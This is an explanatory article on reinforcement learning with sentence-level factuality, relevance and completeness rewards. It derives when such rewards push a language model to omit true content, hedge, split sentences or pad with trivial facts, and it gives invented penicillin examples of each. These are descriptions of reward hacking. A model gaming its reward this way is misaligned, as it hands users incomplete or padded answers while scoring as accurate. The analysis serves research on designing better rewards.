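# How sentence-level rewards for factuality and relevance lead language models to omit, hedge or pad

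## Reinforcement learning with a reward for each sentence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model being trained is called the policy because the training treats it as a rule for choosing the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy writes an answer, a second model called the reward model scores it, and the training then updates the policy to make high-scoring text more likely.

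Some researchers split the single reward for an answer into separate rewards for whether each sentence is true, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether the whole answer is complete. This gives a more precise training signal but also more opportunities for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without making the intended improvement. A model can get more reward by saying less, by hedging sentences so they can't be marked wrong, or by adding true statements that the user didn't ask for.

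*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced the standard method for RLHF, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The difference between two answers' rewards gives the log odds that a contractor prefers one to the other, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that they prefer the answer with the higher reward. Finally, the researchers had the fine-tuned model answer about 31,000 prompts and updated it to earn higher rewards. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward was a noisy measure of quality.

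### One score at the end, or one after each sentence

In ordinary RLHF, each answer gets a single score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, describes the convention of assigning this score to the last token and giving the other tokens only a small penalty (explained below). If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is false, the score doesn't show which one.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, attach scores to segments instead. A segment is a stretch of the answer with its own reward, which the training assigns to the segment's last token. Their illustration is the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy's first sentence is "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes", which is false. The second gives as the reason that water boils at a lower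 temperature there. Ordinary RLHF would give the pair a single score of −0.35. The segment scores look like this:

| | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | |
| Whole answer | | | +0.3 |

The false sentence now scores −0.2 and the true one +0.8, so the training signal separates them. But the second sentence, though true, supports the opposite of the first, and scoring each sentence for truth doesn't detect a faulty link between two sentences.

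Wu and colleagues ran a fairly clean test, on toxic language, of whether more frequent rewards help by themselves, apart from the extra categories. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, scored the text from 0 to 1. One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score when that sentence was added. These drops sum to the starting score minus the final one, so, leaving aside discounting, the two versions rank any two continuations identically and differ only in the timing of the reward. The researchers drew four samples per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence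 rewards. The text also stayed more fluent with the sentence rewards. The gap in toxicity is large, but the continuations ran to 48 tokens at most, so this is evidence about very short texts.

The factuality and relevance rewards in the boiling example don't cancel in this way. Each additional sentence adds its own positive or negative reward, so the total depends on how many sentences the policy writes. This dependence leads to most of the problems described in later sections.

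### How the update uses the scores

Both Ouyang's and Wu's teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value model, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is, roughly, the reward that actually followed minus that prediction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, has an example in which an answer ends up with a reward of 0.73. If the value model predicted 0.45 at an early token, the advantage there is 0.28. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, limits the size of each step by maximising

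$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good token that has already become more than 20% likelier gets no further push. Segment rewards fit into this without any change to the algorithm. A token's advantage draws on all the rewards after it, usually with less weight on distant ones, so a false sentence meets its −0.5 within a few tokens. Its tokens also get some credit or blame for whatever comes later.

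Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, drops the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and their average reward replaces the value model's prediction. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the middle two zero. As Lambert points out, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in the best answer is reinforced as much as the sentence that earned the high reward. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from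 its own step onwards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, applies GRPO to long factual answers. It uses the version with one reward per answer and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The reward depends on a separate verdict on every claim, but the policy receives only one number for the whole answer.

The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) keeps the policy near its starting point. PPO training subtracts $\beta \log(P_\theta / P_{\text{init}})$ from each token's reward, where $P_\theta$ is the token's probability under the current policy and $P_{\text{init}}$ is its probability under the policy before RL. At $\beta = 0.05$, a setting used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.035 for a token that has become twice as likely. Ouyang and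 colleagues added the penalty to prevent over-optimisation of the reward model, and Wu and colleagues added it to keep the text fluent. GRPO puts a similar term in the loss instead of the reward. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty. Even when it is used, it is probably weak protection against answers that say too little, because it measures only the distance from the starting model, and a short, cautious answer can be ordinary text for that model.

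### Automatic fact-checking

A factuality reward needs something to check the facts, and people are too slow and expensive for it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid about $4 to have a single short biography checked by hand. They also built an automatic version, and most later checkers follow its plan:

1. A language model breaks the answer into claims, each a short statement with one piece of information.
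2. A search pulls up evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia in this case.
3. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The score is the share of claims with support.

The case for rewarding units smaller than a sentence is that a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. Human labellers judged that 58.3% of ChatGPT's facts and 42.5% of InstructGPT's were supported. The best automatic variants came within 2 points of the human scores, but these scores are averages over many biographies, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel. Even labelling the facts at random came within 9 points for both models. A training reward depends on the verdicts for one answer at a time, so a small average error is weaker evidence that a variant is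 suitable for training. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is imperfect on individual judgements.

Most answers contain more uncheckable material than biographies, which are nearly all checkable fact. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, fiction and opinion. It searches Google for each claim, and a language model reads up to ten results and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The unsupported label covers both contradicted and inconclusive claims. When annotators checked 320 claims by hand, they found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. A policy can therefore be penalized as much for a true but obscure claim as for a false one, and it receives no penalty for a sentence with nothing verifiable in it.

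The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was still too slow for a reward during training. Chen and colleagues made it fast enough by running the extractions, searches and verdicts in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds.

### Precision and recall

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Wu's team use the terms more loosely, calling relevance a kind of precision and completeness a kind of recall. An answer can have high precision but low recall. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that covers how she lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen. They warn that a model can raise its FActScore by declining to answer or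 by stating fewer facts.

Recall is much harder to measure. For precision, a checker needs the answer and some evidence, whereas recall requires a list of what should have been there, and an open question doesn't come with one. Where the question arrives with source passages, as in the question-answering data of Wu and colleagues, annotators can point to the passage sentence that the answer left out. Without passages, researchers mostly fall back on counting. Song and colleagues take $K$, the median number of facts that a set of models produce in the domain, and define recall as

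$$R = \min(S/K,\ 1)$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer (its detail level, as later sections will call it). The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10, in a domain where $K$ is 20, has precision 0.9, recall 0.45 and F1 0.6. The method is still in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it as its main measure, with GPT-5 running the checks.

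The weakness is that any $K$ supported claims give full recall, whatever they are about. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants. They retrieve documents for each question and extract a list of reference facts. A language model then rates each fact for relevance and for how central it is to the topic, and a weighted version of recall gives more weight to the important facts. This is a better measure of completeness, but it is limited by what the search finds. On biographies, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 13.3%, and across models and datasets the largest group of claims was "not supported", with far fewer contradicted. It is unlikely that almost seven in eight of GPT-4o-mini's claims were false. More likely, the retrieved pages contained too little information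 to confirm them, in which case a reference list drawn from those pages would have gaps too. *LongRecall* (2025), which proposes another recall measure, says that judging completeness for fully open-ended questions remains unsolved.

### Omission, fragmentation and padding

An invented example will show the three ways in which a policy can exploit all this. Suppose someone asks how penicillin became a medicine, and the policy could write this:

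In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed in his London laboratory that a mould had killed the bacteria around it. In 1940 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's group at Oxford showed that penicillin, the substance from the mould, protected infected mice. American factories produced the drug in bulk during the Second World War.

Omission is leaving out true, relevant content because including it would lower the expected reward. The middle sentence has names, a date and an experimental result in it, so it has the most places to go wrong:

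> In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed in his London laboratory that a mould had killed the bacteria around it. The mould made penicillin, which American factories produced in bulk during the Second World War.

Precision is still perfect, but the step that turned a mould into a medicine has gone.

Fragmentation is breaking the answer into hedged or very short segments that earn or escape a score while saying little:

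> Fleming noticed something about a mould. This was in 1928. Work at Oxford may have mattered later. The drug became, in a sense, widely available.

There are now four sentences to score instead of three, and none is easy to mark as false. A checker that extracts only verifiable claims would probably skip the third. Hedging also occurs when a model is rewarded for whole answers. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT, which was trained with one score per answer, still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

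Padding is adding true but irrelevant, trivial or repeated statements that raise the score. Here the policy keeps all three original sentences and goes on:

> Fleming was born in Scotland. London is the capital of the United Kingdom. The Second World War ended in 1945. Penicillin is a medicine.

Every addition has support, so precision holds up and recall by counting rises, though the reader has learned nothing more about the question.

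The text alone doesn't always show which of these has happened. If someone only wanted to know who discovered penicillin, the sentence about Fleming would be a better answer by itself, and cutting the other two would be good editing. To call a cut an omission, we have to judge what the question called for, which is hard to capture in a recall measure.

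## When adding a sentence raises the reward

After training, the model is likely to keep the sentence about Florey and Chain in its penicillin answer only if including it raises the expected reward. That depends on how likely the sentence is to be judged true and on how the training method combines its score with those of the other sentences. Some methods add the scores, some average them, and some give a reward only when every claim is judged true, so a sentence that raises the reward under one method can lower it under another.

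The thresholds in this section are derived from the reward formulas, not from experiments. They leave out the KL penalty, the effect of a sentence on what the policy writes next, and mistakes by the judge (the reward model or automatic fact-checker that gives the verdicts). The sum is simple enough that we can estimate roughly how much leaving these out matters.

### Adding the scores up

Wu and colleagues add up all the scores that fall on a token. The reward for token $t$ is

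$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The index $k$ runs over the reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and $w_k$ is each model's weight. Reward model $k$ divides the answer $y$ to question $x$ into $L_k$ segments and gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x,y,j)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 only at the segment's last token, $T_j^k$. Every other token receives only the KL penalty on the right, where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. The factuality model gives a sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The relevance model does the same for each sub-sentence, a part of a sentence cut at a comma or semicolon. The completeness model gives one score at the end of the answer.

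Take factuality alone. If a sentence is correct with probability $p$, a correct sentence earns a bonus $b$ and an incorrect one costs a penalty $c$, then adding the sentence raises the expected reward when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a correct sentence earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, adding a sentence raises the policy's expected reward when the sentence is more than 50% likely to be correct. If the penalty were three times the bonus, this threshold would rise to 75%.

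The relevance reward also affects whether adding a sentence raises the total reward. In their main question-answering runs, Wu and colleagues gave factuality a weight of 0.5 and relevance a weight of 0.3. Suppose a sentence has two sub-sentences, each with a 0.4 chance of passing as relevant. Each sub-sentence has an expected relevance reward of 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.06, so together they lower the expected total by 0.12. If the sentence has probability $p$ of being true, its expected factuality reward is 0.5 × (2$p$ − 1), which exceeds 0.12 only when $p$ > 0.62. A sentence with a 60% chance of being true would therefore lower the expected total, though it would raise it if only factuality were rewarded.

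A false sentence can also raise the total reward if a comma splits it into two sub-sentences. If both are certain to pass as relevant, they add 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 penalty for a false sentence. In the boiling-water example, the false sentence "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" has no comma, so it earned the relevance reward once and scored −0.2. Reworded as "At high altitudes, water takes longer to boil", it has two sub-sentences and would score +0.1 if the relevance model passed both.

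A summed reward also tends to rise with the number of segments. Counting only factuality, at a weight of 0.5, ten sentences that are each 90% likely to be true have an expected reward of 4. Twenty sentences that are each 80% likely to be true have an expected reward of 6, although the longer answer contains about four false sentences instead of one. The policy also has a direct incentive to split sentences, because this can raise the reward without adding content. Suppose a sentence states two facts, each independently 80% likely to be right. The whole sentence is right 64% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.14. Split into two sentences, the same facts have a combined expected reward of 0.6.

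Errors by the judge can change the threshold for adding a sentence, because the policy receives +1 for a favourable verdict whether or not the sentence is true. If the factuality judge is right 80% of the time about true and false sentences alike, the threshold for factuality alone stays at 0.5, but each sentence's expected reward shrinks towards zero. The fixed relevance penalty of 0.12 then matters more, and the threshold in the worked case rises from 0.62 to 0.70. Lopsided errors can have a larger effect. A checker that never passes a false claim but finds support for only 60% of true ones raises the factuality threshold from 0.5 to about 0.83. VeriScore probably makes errors of this kind, because it counts inconclusive claims as unsupported.

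With the KL penalty, sentences above the threshold become more common, and those just below it become rarer without disappearing. If the policy's only choice is whether to include a sentence, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the initial odds of including it by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the sentence's expected reward. Wu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.3$ for the question-answering runs. At that value, the odds of including a sentence would fall by about a third if $\Delta = -0.12$ and be multiplied by about five if $\Delta = +0.5$.

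Later sentences matter mainly because space is limited. Wu and colleagues capped answers at 200 tokens. Once an answer fills that limit, a sentence raises the total reward only if it earns more than what the policy could have written in the same space, so replacing a sentence with $p$ = 0.6 by one with $p$ = 0.9 can raise the reward. A cap stops the summed reward from growing indefinitely, but it also favours short sentences because more of them fit.

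### Averaging the scores

Factual precision is an average, $F/T$, for an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$. Plain precision ranks an answer with one claim that the policy is sure of (1.0) above an answer with 49 correct claims out of 50 (0.98). Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own task, where a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than 50 without an error.

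The precision term in their reward is the smoothed form $F/(T+1)$. They say they add the 1 to avoid division by zero, but it also reverses which answer scores higher. The single sure claim now scores 1/2 = 0.50 and the long answer 49/51 = 0.96.

Whether one more claim helps follows from a line of algebra. Adding a claim that is correct with probability $p$ takes the expected smoothed score from $F/(T+1)$ to $(F+p)/(T+2)$, and

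$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

So the new claim's probability of being correct has to be higher than the answer's current score. For plain precision, the same steps give $p > F/T$.

Both thresholds rise as the answer gets better. In an answer with a smoothed score of 0.5, adding a claim with a 60% chance of being right raises the expected score. But if the policy has made ten claims that are each 99% likely to be right, its expected score is 9.9/11 = 0.90, and adding a claim that is 85% likely to be right would lower it. If the reward were instead a sum of +1 for each right claim and −1 for each wrong one, that claim would add 0.7 on average. Averaging therefore gives more accurate policies a stronger incentive to leave out claims that are probably right.

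Some of a policy's claims are usually safer than others, and it maximises expected plain precision by keeping only the safest. If every claim were equally risky, expected plain precision would be the same at any length, and the smoothed form would slightly favour longer answers. The smoothed form offsets the incentive to omit riskier claims when answers are very short, but this effect fades quickly. After one correct claim, adding another raises the expected smoothed reward only if its probability of being correct is above 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.8 after four correct claims and 0.95 after nineteen.

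In the example above, adding one 85% claim lowers the smoothed score by only about 0.004. That difference gives a weak signal because Chen and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it would make the same difference count for much more when the answers in a group scored almost alike.

Padding can also raise an average. An answer with 8 of 10 claims supported has a precision of 0.80. If the policy adds ten statements as obvious as "London is the capital of the United Kingdom", precision rises to 18/20 = 0.90, although the two unsupported claims remain. The algebra here describes only the precision term of Chen and colleagues' reward, which also has terms for detail and relevance that change the thresholds.

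### All or nothing

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. A long answer gets 1 if all its claims are supported and 0 otherwise, minus two penalties described below. If each claim is independently correct with probability $p$, an answer with $n$ claims gets the 1 with probability $p^n$. At 95% accuracy per claim, an answer with 14 claims is entirely correct 49% of the time, and an answer with 5 claims is entirely correct 77% of the time.

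Each new claim multiplies the chance of success by its own $p$, so it lowers that chance unless it is certain to pass. When claims are equally reliable but not certain, longer answers are therefore less likely to succeed. An answer with no claims cannot contain a false one, and Wang and colleagues count such answers as correct when they evaluate long answers.

The independence assumption probably exaggerates the risk of adding a claim. On a benchmark of questions with a reference document, one model made 14.2 claims per answer before the training, and 85.2% of the claims were correct. If errors were independent, about 10% of answers would be entirely correct, but the measured share was 35.0%. One likely reason is that errors cluster, since a model that misunderstands a document gets several claims wrong in the same answer and few elsewhere. Answers also vary in length, and short ones raise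 the share that are entirely correct. Clustering makes an extra claim less risky on a subject that the model knows well. It also means that when the model adds a false claim, the answer often already contains one, and the rule gives the policy no reason to avoid a second.

Wang and colleagues subtract up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for thin content. The content penalty is 0.2 for an answer that only answers the question, 0.1 for one with some additional relevant information and zero for a rich one. At 95% accuracy per claim, going from 5 claims to 10 lowers the chance of a perfect answer by about 0.175, so the expected reward would rise slightly if the additions moved the answer from the thinnest grade to the richest. Going from 5 to 14 lowers the chance by about 0.29, which is more than avoiding the full penalty can offset. At 99% accuracy, the same step lowers it by only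 0.08, and moving up one grade would offset that. A penalty of this size can therefore preserve details that the policy is very likely to get right, but it does little for less certain ones. Wang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from their training, so nothing in the reward kept the policy near its original length.

Scoring an answer by its worst segment is a milder version of the same idea, since a new segment can lower the minimum but never raise it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up scores for the steps of a mathematical solution during training invited reward hacking, and that taking the minimum reduced it. With the sum, the run collapsed at training step 25. They attribute this to the sum favouring solution steps that think about the problem, which scored well, over those that try to solve it. With the minimum, hacking did not appear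 until about training step 270, when the model began to give irrelevant or empty replies such as "Thank you." Solution steps aren't factual sentences, but the sum failed in the way the algebra predicts, because adding a type of segment that reliably scores above zero raises the reward whether or not the segment helps.

### When the reward arrives

The completeness reward in the fine-grained runs should encourage the model to keep sentences that the local rewards discourage. In the worked case, a sentence with $p$ = 0.5 has an expected local reward of −0.12. If including it raises the completeness score by 0.5, then at a weight of 0.3 this adds 0.15 at the end of the answer, and the total becomes +0.03. A gain of 0.5 is modest, since under the completeness model's formula it corresponds to a 62% chance that the answer with the sentence is preferred to the one without.

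But the local rewards arrive within a few tokens, and the completeness reward arrives at the last token of the answer. PPO usually computes the advantage of a token with generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \lambda^{t'-t}\,\delta_{t'}, \qquad \delta_{t'} = r_{t'} + V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})$$

Here $V(s_{t'})$ is the value model's prediction just before token $t'$. Each $\delta$ is the reward at a token plus the change in that prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight of later tokens falls. The formula can also include a separate discount on future rewards, but according to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), language model training commonly omits it so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

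Wu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.95$ for the fine-grained runs. With no other discount, a reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006, while one 20 tokens away has a weight of 0.36. Suppose the sentence in the worked case begins 100 tokens before the end of the answer and its local rewards arrive 20 tokens after it begins. At the sentence's first token, the weighted local penalty is about −0.043 and the weighted completeness gain is +0.0009. The direct signal is therefore clearly negative, even though the full sum was positive.

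The value model can correct this. If it detects, as the policy writes the sentence, that the answer will be more complete, its prediction rises by 0.15, and that rise enters the nearby $\delta$ at almost full weight. With a perfect value model, $\lambda$ wouldn't bias the result. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains that a lower $\lambda$ can make the advantages less noisy but more sensitive to the value model's errors, and that at $\lambda = 1$ the formula reduces to the actual reward minus the prediction.

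The evidence on how well value models do this comes from mathematical reasoning, and it is discouraging. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped solutions at several points, had the policy finish each one many times, and used the success rates to estimate whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between points. A standard value model predicted the direction correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint they evaluated and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one example, a false step reduced the estimated chance of success by 0.99, but the value model predicted a small increase. These solutions were long and received a single reward at the end. Predicting the completeness of an answer of at most 200 tokens is probably easier, because the value model can often detect which facts the answer already contains.

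Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, show that if the value model's training targets also use $\lambda$ below 1, the final reward has little effect on the targets for early tokens, so the value model has trouble learning to predict it. They propose $\lambda = 1$ for those targets and a lower value for the policy. Wu and colleagues' formula for value targets has no $\lambda$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so their value model had a fair chance of learning about completeness.

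Yuan and colleagues also show that a biased value model can shorten answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length. They initialised the value model from a reward model, a common practice, and its predictions were too low for early tokens. This inflated those tokens' advantages, and the outputs became much shorter. Wu and colleagues initialised theirs from an ordinary pretrained model, so this bias probably didn't affect their results. Still, a fall in length during PPO training doesn't by itself show that the reward favours brevity.

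A higher $\lambda$ would give the final reward more direct weight. *Le Critique* (2026) reports a setting of about 0.99989, chosen so that the first token of an 8,192-token response keeps about 40% of the final signal. By the same standard, a 200-token answer would need about 0.995. Wu and colleagues' search fits this pattern, selecting 0.99 for the comparison runs with one reward at the end and 0.95 for the runs with segment rewards, though the search covered other settings at the same time. The completeness reward was therefore used with the value that suited the local rewards.

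The timing problem affects methods that combine segment rewards with a reward at the end, but not the GRPO training of Chen and colleagues, which gives every token of an answer the same advantage.

The table collects the thresholds, with $p$ as the probability that the new segment or claim passes.

| Aggregation rule | When an addition raises the expected reward | Predicted failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
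| Sum of +1 and −1, factuality only | $p$ > 0.5 | Too many sentences, split into short ones |
| Sum with relevance, two sub-sentences at 0.4 | $p$ > 0.62 | Omission of background that may look irrelevant |
| Plain precision, $F/T$ | $p$ > $F/T$ | Very short answers, or padding with certain facts |
| Smoothed precision, $F/(T+1)$ | $p$ > $F/(T+1)$ | Omission of fairly likely claims from accurate answers, or padding |
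| All or nothing, before penalties | Never; only $p$ = 1 costs nothing | Few claims, or none |
| Local sum plus completeness at the last token | Depends on the value model | Omission of early content that only completeness rewards |

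## The fine-grained RLHF experiment and its reward models

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how often the judge is right, and Wu and colleagues measured how often each of their three reward models agreed with human annotators. Their experiment is small by current standards. The policy, T5-large, has fewer than a billion parameters and answered questions from supplied passages. But the annotators marked individual errors, and Wu and colleagues released the data, so others have kept using it. For example, *Merge and Guide*, a 2025 paper on balancing several objectives during generation, used the dataset and all three reward models as a test.

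### The questions and the annotations

The dataset, QA-Feedback, takes its questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with human-written answers of about 65 words. One question is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Two men held the office that year, so a good answer names both and explains the change. Wu and colleagues attached Wikipedia passages with the relevant facts to the questions. They used 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

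The experiment started with fine-tuning T5-large on 1,000 of the human-written answers. The resulting model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and annotators checked one answer to each. The 15 annotators, chosen through a qualification task, highlighted every stretch of text with an error. They also listed the passage sentences that the answer should have used, and rewrote the answer to fix the problems.

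| Error type | Unit | Agreement between two annotators | How common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence | 83% | 76% of marked spans |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 24% of marked spans |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 75% of answers |

The agreement figures come from 300 examples that two people annotated. The annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether a sub-sentence or sentence contained one, which is why Wu and colleagues chose these units. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If two people each called 75% of answers incomplete at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time.

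Annotators first judged whether a span was relevant, and checked its facts only if it was. False statements that were also irrelevant were therefore counted only as irrelevant, so the 76% and 24% don't show that irrelevance was three times as common as falsehood.

The annotators could also see the human-written answer, and they counted background information as relevant only if that answer had used it. Wu and colleagues' project page describes completeness more broadly, as covering everything in the passages that relates to the question. Under the annotators' rule, a helpful detail could count as irrelevant because one ASQA writer had left it out.

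The reference answers also complicate the claim of lower cost. Marking errors in an answer took about 6 minutes, and writing one took 15. At those rates, 1,000 written answers and 2,853 annotated ones take about 535 hours, while writing all 3,853 takes about 963. But the annotators in this experiment relied on answers that someone had already written. Wu and colleagues say annotation wouldn't normally need these reference answers, but they didn't test it without them.

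### How the reward models learned

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a model that reads long texts and, as used here, outputs scores instead of writing.

The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, but not the passages. A separator precedes each sub-sentence of the answer, and at each separator the model predicts whether the next sub-sentence contains an error of the first type. The reward is −1 if it predicts an error and +1 if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues trained the model on 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without.

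Before building these examples, they discarded marked spans shorter than five words because, they reasoned, such spans usually carried little information or came from overly strict annotators. A four-word sub-sentence marked as irrelevant therefore got the training label "no error" unless a longer marked span overlapped it. This probably taught the model to tolerate short irrelevant fragments.

The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences, but it also takes the passages as input. Its training data had 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 without one. Wu and colleagues left out sentences that annotators had marked only for irrelevance, since nobody had checked whether those were true. The model still scores such sentences during policy training, so those scores extrapolate beyond its training data.

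Completeness needed a different approach, because Wu and colleagues thought that people compare whole answers more reliably than they classify them. They built the comparisons automatically:

1. They matched each sub-sentence of the annotator's corrected answer to the passage sentence with the most similar wording. This gave a list of passage sentences that a complete answer would draw on.
2. They sampled four answers from the fine-tuned model and matched those to passage sentences in the same way.
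3. They paired the sampled answers, treating the one that covered more of the list as more complete.

This produced 6,821 pairs. The completeness model outputs a single number $R$ for an answer, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_p)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_p$ is the more complete answer to question $x$, $y_l$ is the less complete one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The matching was correct in over 90% of the 50 cases that Wu and colleagues checked by hand, which they put down to the policy's habit of copying from the passages. It measures shared wording, though. An answer could match a passage sentence while getting its point wrong, and extra sentences never reduce coverage.

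How much the completeness reward counts depends on how the training rescales $R$. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which followed the settings of Wu and colleagues, lists a mean of −0.4468 and a standard deviation of 8.3012 for the completeness model. The training therefore probably subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation before applying the weight of 0.3. The worked case in the previous section assumed that one sentence raised the completeness score by 0.5. After rescaling, a gain of 0.5 needs a raw difference of about 4.2, which corresponds to a 98% chance of being the more complete answer. A raw difference of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance, would add only about 0.02 to the reward, far less than the local penalty of 0.12. The completeness reward therefore probably protects less against omission than the worked case suggested.

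For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary preference model on 14,981 pairs of answers. The same annotators had chosen the better answer overall in each pair.

### What the reward models get wrong

The last column below gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, assuming the development set had the same mix of labels as the training set. For pairs, it gives the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing.

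| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy without reading the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factuality | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness (pairs) | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference (pairs) | 57.2% | 50% |

The factuality model has the highest accuracy but improves on its baseline by only about 10 points. The overall preference model is barely better than chance, although it had more than twice as many pairs as the completeness model. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific kind of error. That seems right, but it also means that the ordinary RLHF they compare against uses a weak preference model.

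The paper also reports F1 scores of 68.5 for relevance and 67.5 for factuality. If these refer to the "has error" label and the mix of labels is again the same, we can calculate how often each model made each kind of mistake. The relevance model passed about 31% of irrelevant sub-sentences and rejected about 30% of relevant ones. The factuality model passed about 28% of false sentences and rejected about 20% of true ones. With factuality as the only reward, adding a sentence would then raise the expected reward if it had more than a 42% chance of being true, instead of 50%.

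Wu and colleagues looked at 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model disagreed with the annotators, and all 20 contained background information. The model had rejected some background that the annotators considered relevant and accepted some closely related background that they had marked as irrelevant. It rarely rejected a direct answer.

This suggests two opposite incentives, neither of which the experiment tested. If the reward model tends to reject useful background on some kinds of question, the policy can get more reward by omitting it and giving only the direct answer. The policy can also get more reward by padding its answers with related but unnecessary background where the reward model tends to accept it. Discarding short spans may create a third incentive, to break irrelevant material into fragments of a few words.

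The factuality model's mistakes often involved sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages. Wu and colleagues don't say whether it more often rejected true paraphrases or passed false ones. If it rejected true ones, copying the passages would be the safer way to earn the reward. The completeness model, trained on matches in wording, probably favours copying as well.

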